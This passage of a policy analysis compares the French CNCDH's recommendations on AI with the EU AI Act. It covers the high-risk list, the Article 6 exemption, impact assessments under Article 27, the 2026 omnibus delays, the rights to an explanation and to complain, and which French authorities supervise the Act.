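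One remedy would be to let affected groups challenge the risk grade. The law could also name some uses that always count as high-risk, as Annex III does, so that a benefits office could not argue that its system falls outside the category. This is why a fixed list and an assessment by the deployer work better together than either would alone.

### The list and outside checks

The EDPB and EDPS welcomed the idea of matching the rules to the risk, but warned that an exhaustive list might have a "black-and-white effect". A use left off the list would escape the requirements even if it were nearly as dangerous as one on it. They noted that the list left out AI used to set insurance premiums, to assess medical treatments or for health research.

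They also wanted outside bodies to check high-risk systems before they went on the market, whereas the draft let most providers of Annex III systems check their own. The CNCDH called the provider's procedures necessary but insufficient, and wanted to supplement them with supervision by the people affected. An outside body would be more independent than a deployer assessing itself. But it would examine the product before sale and couldn't see how a particular benefits office later used it, so the two proposals complement each other.

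The adopted Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for other kinds, such as car insurance. It would cover an insurer that used AI to set health premiums for the sporty dog owners in the CNCDH's example. Progress on outside checks was more limited, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU confirmed in 2026 that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside check.

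### The dispute over Article 6

In 2023 many critics of the list defended it. The Council had proposed to exempt listed systems whose role was "purely accessory", according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre*. The negotiators then considered amendments to Article 6 that would let providers judge whether their own systems posed a significant risk.

EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023) carried a demand from more than 115 organisations for a return to the Commission's original wording. Equinet and ENNHRI objected that providers lacked the necessary knowledge of equality and fundamental rights, and would have an incentive to play down the risks to avoid scrutiny. They added that Parliament's own legal service had criticised the amendment.

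This looks like a change of mind. In a November 2021 statement published by Amnesty International, civil society groups had called the draft's approach to risk "dysfunctional" because risk also depends on the context in which an organisation uses a system.

But one can consistently think that the list is too short and that companies should not be able to remove themselves from it. The CNCDH wanted deployers to do more than the list required, while the amendment would have let providers do less. In its 2023 common position, ENNHRI combined the two views by defending the list and asking for at least a light assessment of systems outside it.

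The argument about incentives also applies to the CNCDH's own scheme. If a provider will understate risks to avoid regulation, a deployer may well do so to avoid a consultation. The consequences would be less serious, because a deployer that chose too low a grade would still have to produce an assessment, and the provider's duties would not change.

The final Act contains a narrower exemption. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does purely preparatory work. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

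Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them, so it probably covers the office's fraud software. The software profiles people by scoring individual claimants, so its provider could not use the exemption.

In May 2026 the Commission consulted the public on draft guidelines that interpret the four conditions narrowly. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement.

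Providers that claim the exemption must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission later proposed abolishing this registration, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* reports that the final agreement kept it. According to ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, however, the public entry will no longer include the justification for the exemption or the member states where the system is available. Authorities can still request the provider's reasoning, but journalists and associations will find it harder to spot a doubtful claim.

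### The assessment in the adopted Act

The Commission's draft had no fundamental rights impact assessment. Parliament asked for one, and Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request* reports that in July 2023 the Spanish presidency of the Council asked member states whether they could accept it. The resulting Article 27 adopts the CNCDH's basic idea but applies it to far fewer organisations.

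The law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #6* explains who must carry out an assessment. The duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services when they use systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary company that ranks job applicants with AI does not have this duty, even though the system is high-risk and the CNCDH named personnel management in its opinion.

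The deployer must describe how and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also set out its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

| | CNCDH | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Every deployer | Mainly public bodies and providers of public services |
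| Is AI necessary at all? | The deployer must answer | Article 27 doesn't ask |
| Consultation | Expected if the risk is high | A recital encourages it |
| Who receives the assessment | Affected people on request, at least when the risk is low | The market surveillance authority |
| Supervision during use | Includes staff and affected people if the risk is significant | The deployer monitors the system and updates the assessment |

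The most important omission in Article 27 is that it doesn't require deployers to consider whether to use AI at all. A benefits office can complete every part of the assessment without comparing its software with random checks. ENNHRI wants the official questionnaire for deployers to include "zero questions", which come from a Council of Europe method for assessing AI. Deployers would have to say whether AI is the most suitable solution, whether they considered alternatives without automation, and what would happen if they did not use AI.

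ENNHRI also wants deployers to consult affected people throughout the process and consider harm to society as a whole. It would give severity more weight than likelihood, so that a very severe but unlikely harm still gets priority. The CNCDH had listed both factors without saying how to weigh them.

Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the Act does not require them to consult anyone or to share supervision. This falls well short of Recommendations 10 and 11. The Act is stronger than the opinion in one respect, since it requires deployers to send the results of their assessment to a public authority, though the authority doesn't have to approve them before the deployer starts using the system.

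### The 2026 amendments

None of these duties on high-risk systems apply yet. The amending regulation, often called the AI omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them would have taken effect. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed the rules for Annex III systems, including Article 27, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and that many member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time.

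The omnibus kept the fundamental rights impact assessment, despite pressure from some companies to abolish it. Deployers may now refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already meets one of the obligations. This avoids duplicate work, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that it might reduce the fundamental rights assessment to data protection risks. The official questionnaire could help prevent this if it includes separate questions about rights such as non-discrimination and access to benefits.

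In 2021 the EDPB and EDPS argued against exempting systems already in use, but most operators of existing high-risk systems will have to comply only if they significantly change the design. Public authorities will have to comply even without such a change, but they have until August 2030. That deadline applies to a benefits office that introduces fraud-detection software before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change it, and it falls more than eight years after the CNCDH asked for an assessment before first use.

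## Rights of affected people and enforcement

The 2021 draft gave affected people no right to complain or seek redress. The EDPB and EDPS noted that the draft did not refer to individuals affected by AI systems, called this a "blind spot", and urged lawmakers to add rights and remedies to the text. *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), a civil society statement issued that November, made the same criticism.

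Suppose a bank's credit-scoring software gives a loan applicant a low score, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. The draft Act listed credit scoring as high-risk, so the software's provider would have had to prepare a lot of documentation. But the bank would not have had to tell the applicant about the software or explain her score, and no authority would have had to hear her complaint. The CNCDH's last five recommendations try to improve the position of people like her.

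### The rights people already had

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law allows it with suitable safeguards. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

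The CNCDH criticised the number of exceptions to Article 22 of the GDPR and its failure to cover anonymised data. For a loan applicant, a bigger problem is that the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If software alone refuses her, she can ask for a human to intervene. But if a loan officer confirms the refusal, the bank can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, even if the officer approves every score within seconds. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, well after the opinion. Its *SCHUFA* judgment treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision in itself when the lender draws heavily on it.

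French law goes further, but only for public administrations. They must tell people when they have used an algorithm to make an individual decision. On request, they must also explain in an intelligible form:

- how, and how much, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- which data it processed and where they came from;
- the criteria and, where applicable, the weight of each in the person's case;
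- the operations the algorithm carried out.

The duty to tell people has many exceptions, including national defence, foreign policy, public security and the prevention of offences of any kind. A benefits office might invoke the last to avoid telling claimants about its fraud-detection software.

### Being told, and being told why

Recommendation 17 would require organisations to tell people whenever they are exposed to an AI system, and whenever a decision about them rests partly or wholly on an algorithm. The CNCDH wanted no exceptions. It argued that the French rules confuse the fact that an office used an algorithm with the details of how the algorithm works. Lawmakers originally wrote the exceptions in those rules for access to administrative documents. Secrecy may justify withholding the details, but it rarely justifies hiding the algorithm's existence, which a person may need to know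 about to appeal.

This is convincing for decisions, since telling a claimant that software flagged her file does not teach her how to deceive it. It is less convincing when people are merely exposed to an AI system. The CNCDH itself would have allowed police to use facial recognition to stop an imminent attack, and notifying the attacker could defeat that purpose. Spam filters and route planners are also AI systems under a broad definition, and people would soon ignore constant notices about them.

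The CNCDH was more hesitant about explanations. In Recommendation 19, it asks administrations to explain how the algorithm works and what role humans may play in the decision. Only the explanation of the human role adds much to French law. For private organisations, the CNCDH only suggests considering a similar duty.

It is hard to see why the recommendation only calls for reflection, since the reasoning before it goes further. The CNCDH names banks, insurers and social networks as candidates, and rejects the argument that intellectual property is an obstacle. A bank would have to give the main criteria for its decision in plain language, for example that the applicant's existing repayments were too high for her income, but it would not have to publish its source code.

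The CNCDH acknowledges that the designers of a deep learning system sometimes cannot explain how it reached its results. The CNCDH doesn't say whether a bank should then stop using the system or could give an approximate explanation.

### Human review and automation bias

Recommendation 18 would let anyone have a human review a decision based "totally or partly" on an algorithm if it had significant consequences for them. This would cover someone refused a loan, whether or not a loan officer had confirmed the refusal. It would also close a gap in Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows a bank to weaken an applicant's rights by giving a human a minimal role in the decision.

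The CNCDH found some support for human review in case law. France's Constitutional Council had ruled that an administration cannot rely on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person must check every match from France's system for detecting terrorist connections before the authorities act against anyone. Those cases involved secrecy and terrorism, so they don't show that every refused loan needs a review. The CNCDH's better argument is that a person can consider circumstances the software leaves out.

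Recommendation 15 covers human checks more generally, including those made before a decision. How thorough the checks are would depend on the risk. In some cases, a group might do the checking instead of one person, or the reviewer might need information that the software did not use.

The CNCDH worried that these checks would achieve little because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's result. An officer who has seen a hundred sensible scores will probably look less carefully at the next one. Incentives can make this worse. If accepting a score takes one click and rejecting it takes a written report, a busy officer will accept some doubtful scores. An officer may also fear being blamed if they approve a loan against the software's advice and the customer defaults.

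The CNCDH wanted staff who use the software to know how reliable it is, what data it uses and how it weighs that data. It recommended training them on the software's limits and not imposing extra formalities on those who depart from the software's advice. The 2021 draft already required providers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, but a provider does not control the internal paperwork of a bank that uses its system.

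However, a ban on extra formalities could leave the bank without the records it needs to notice if officers mostly override low scores for applicants who resemble themselves. Asking officers for a short reason whether they accept or reject the score would keep those records without making it easier to accept the score than to reject it.

Recommendation 18 also sets no deadline for the review and does not require the reviewer to give reasons or to be someone other than the officer who made the original decision. If the same officer reviews the file and sees the same score, they will probably confirm the refusal.

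In Recommendation 15, the CNCDH also asks public services always to keep a human agent available. It took this request from the Defender of Rights, who had reported in 2022 on the move of public services online. The CNCDH argued that automation would make people feel even more alienated and make it harder for them to assert their rights. The request is reasonable but only partly about AI, because a web form that doesn't use AI can also leave a claimant with nobody to ask.

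### Choosing how a system works

Recommendation 16 would give "users of AI systems" a right to configure the systems' criteria. The reasoning makes clear that the CNCDH means the people exposed to the system, but elsewhere in the opinion "user" means the deployer. Under that definition, the recommendation appears to let a social network configure its own algorithm.

The idea comes from the CNCDH's 2021 opinion on online hate. Social network users have little control over what an algorithm shows them, and the CNCDH thought freedom of conscience required that they have more. They might, for example, ask to see posts in chronological order. The CNCDH wanted to extend this right to chatbots and other systems that people interact with.

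It would not help the loan applicant, who cannot choose the criteria for her own creditworthiness. Even for chatbots, the CNCDH does not say which settings people could change or whether a company could refuse to let them switch off safety features.

### Somewhere to complain

None of the CNCDH's 19 recommendations names a supervisory authority, creates a complaint procedure or addresses fines. If the bank reviewed the loan and refused it again, the applicant could only go to court or rely on other laws. The draft already provided for national authorities and large fines, so the CNCDH may have thought it dealt with enforcement well enough. But the draft did not require those authorities to listen to affected people, so the CNCDH's new rights would have depended mostly on the goodwill of the organisations that had to respect them.

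The EDPB and EDPS had paid much more attention to enforcement. They objected that the draft did not require the supervisory authorities to be independent and made them report to the Commission on some tasks. They wanted member states to choose their data protection authorities for this role, as these already supervise AI systems that process personal data. They also proposed a single point of contact for each AI system, so that people and companies would know where to go.

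The EDPB and EDPS were recommending the EDPB's own members to enforce the Act, but they had good reasons. Most AI systems covered by the Act would process personal data, and two regulators might otherwise reach different conclusions about the same software. However, a data protection authority may know less about hiring or lending than a sector regulator. In a press release of 24 October 2023, the EDPS again favoured data protection authorities but wanted them to cooperate with bodies that had specific expertise. The EDPS also called for a right to complain to an authority when a provider or deployer breaks the Act.

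According to the November 2021 civil society statement, the Commission expected national supervisory authorities to need 1 to 25 full-time posts per member state. The signatories considered this clearly insufficient.

ENNHRI wanted a right to complain as well, and a role for human rights institutions in enforcement. It also wanted the provider or deployer to bear the burden of proof. The loan applicant could then have taken her case to an authority, and the bank or the software company would have had to show that it had respected her rights. Equinet (2023) made a similar proposal for discrimination caused by AI. EU discrimination law already shifts the burden once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but someone who sees only her own refusal will struggle to find such facts.

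In their November 2023 statement, Equinet and ENNHRI argued that equality bodies, human rights institutions and other public interest organisations should be able to complain in their own name, without an identifiable victim, because people often do not know that an AI system has violated their rights. They also objected to limiting collective redress to consumer law, because people can be harmed as benefits claimants or migrants rather than as consumers.

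The civil society coalitions made similar demands. The 2021 statement called for an organisation's complaint to trigger an investigation, and the July 2023 statement, which Access Now published, called for "standalone complaints" by public interest organisations.

In 2022 the CNCDH also recognised that individuals rarely notice discrimination by algorithms, but it relied on deployers and affected people to monitor systems together. Allowing outside complaints as well would have been useful, since a deployer may not want to publicise what the monitoring finds. The CNCDH later supported such complaints when it backed the joint statement in 2023.

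By April 2023, the dispute was more about what complaints should achieve than whether to allow them. In a statement that month on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, ENNHRI and Equinet (2023) noted that the Council of the EU's position on the AI Act already included a complaints mechanism. For the treaty, they wanted authorities with the power to investigate, decide individual cases and impose sanctions.

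### What the adopted Act offers

The final Act gives affected people more than the 2021 draft did, and in one respect more than the CNCDH had firmly asked for.

| What the CNCDH wanted | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|
| To know about the algorithm, without exception | Deployers must tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about them, with different rules for policing |
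| Human review of any significant decision | No general right, though the GDPR still applies |
| An intelligible explanation from administrations, perhaps later from companies | A right to an explanation from either, for most systems in Annex III |
| A human agent in public services | Nothing |
| A right to configure systems | Nothing, but the Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms offer a feed that is not based on profiling |

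Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can cover a bank's loan decision even if a loan officer was involved, because it is enough that the bank based the decision on the system's output.

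Article 86 has several limits. It does not cover critical infrastructure or anything outside Annex III. Annex III's entry on creditworthiness excludes fraud detection, for instance, so if fraud software leads a bank to freeze a customer's account, the customer may get no explanation under the Act. EU and national law can create further exceptions. The article also applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes in a comment that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions therefore take priority. Article 86 is most useful when a human has been involved enough for those rules not to apply.

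Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with the law. The complainant needs only grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. This largely satisfies the demand to allow complaints without a victim.

The authority's duties in response to a complaint are much weaker. It must take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not oblige it to investigate each one, reach a decision or tell the complainant the outcome. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must inform people of the progress and outcome of their complaints, and they can go to court if it doesn't. A complaint under the AI Act must also concern a breach of the Act, so it won't help someone who was treated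 unfairly by software that complies with it.

The European Commission's *Recital 170* page gives the official justification that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. These remedies work in some cases, such as discrimination a victim can prove, but do little for people who cannot find out what the software did. The Act does not shift the burden of proof, although ENNHRI had wanted it to. A proposed directive on AI liability would have made some compensation claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

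Under the Act, companies that use banned systems can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But the Act sets no maximum fine for breaching the duty to explain a decision, so member states have to decide how to punish a bank that ignores an applicant's request for an explanation.

### Supervision in France

On 9 September 2025, the French Ministry of Economy and Finance announced its plan for dividing responsibilities under the AI Act among national authorities, according to Bossi Malafosse's *AI regulation distribution of responsibilities between French national authorities*. DGCCRF and DGE's *Autorités françaises pour l'AI Act* (2025) contains the details. The DGCCRF, which handles consumer protection and fraud, coordinates day-to-day enforcement. The DGE, the directorate for business, coordinates strategy and represents France on the EU's AI Board.

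The plan assigns the bans as follows:

| Banned practice | French authority |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities | DGCCRF and Arcom, the media regulator |
| Social scoring | DGCCRF and CNIL |
| Predicting individual crime, scraping faces for databases, emotion recognition at work or school, biometric categorisation, live biometric identification by police | CNIL |

The EDPB and EDPS therefore got part of what they wanted. The CNIL, which is responsible for the bans that most concern surveillance, is independent. But both coordinators are departments of a ministry that also promotes French business, so they fall well short of the complete independence the EDPB and EDPS had called for. The number of authorities may also confuse complainants. For credit scoring, a guide by the vendor Glacis (2026) identifies the ACPR, the banking and insurance supervisor, as the relevant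 authority.

The plan also needed a basis in French law. In February 2026 a committee of the Sénat (2026) amended a wide-ranging bill that would adapt French law to EU rules and designate national authorities.

Article 77 creates a separate role for bodies that protect fundamental rights. They can obtain information that organisations keep under the Act and, if it is not enough to establish an infringement, request a technical test of a high-risk system. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (2025) describes itself as one of these bodies, and Glacis lists France's Defender of Rights as another.

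The CNCDH does not appear to have these powers, because Article 77 is for bodies that "supervise or enforce" obligations under EU law and the CNCDH is an advisory body. The Dutch institute also handles individual discrimination cases, which in France go to the Defender of Rights. ENNHRI's hope that human rights institutions would help enforce the Act has therefore been better fulfilled in countries where the same body gives advice and handles discrimination cases.

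The 2026 amendments changed how these bodies obtain documents under Article 77. The 2024 version, which the European Commission's *Article 77* page still shows, let them request documents about the systems in Annex III and required them only to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the final text of the amendments from the Council of the EU (2026), they must ask that authority, which obtains the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. They can now request "any information or documentation" under the Act, not just documents about Annex III systems.

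While the amendments were still under negotiation, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* predicted that the new route would lead to friction, delays and possibly refusals. The final text requires market surveillance authorities to act "without undue delay" but sets no deadline. It also preserves any power that rights bodies have under other laws to request information directly. The Defender of Rights can still use its own investigative powers, so the change may matter less in France than in countries whose institutions have weaker powers.

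In 2026 the French government also created Ariane, which guides how public institutions use AI and digital systems but does not handle complaints about benefits decisions. Telecompaper's *French govt establishes new authority for AI and digital systems* (2026) reports that Ariane replaces the state's digital directorate and aims to improve shared services and prevent waste.

### The loan applicant in late 2026

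The right to complain has applied since 2 August 2026, but the loan applicant has few grounds for complaint so far because the main duties on high-risk systems start only in December 2027. The amendments did not postpone her right to an explanation under Article 86, but they did postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

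She may have to wait longer if the bank's software is already on the market. Under the Council of the EU's text, the exemption for existing high-risk systems also covers new copies of the same model. On a literal reading, a private bank could buy one in 2028 and still owe her no explanation under Article 86.

An applicant for an ordinary consumer loan would do better to rely on the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive than on the AI Act. The directive was due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, it gives the applicant the right to an explanation, to put their case to a human and to request a review of the decision. This is close to what the CNCDH recommended, but it covers only credit, so a job applicant rejected by software has no equivalent rights.
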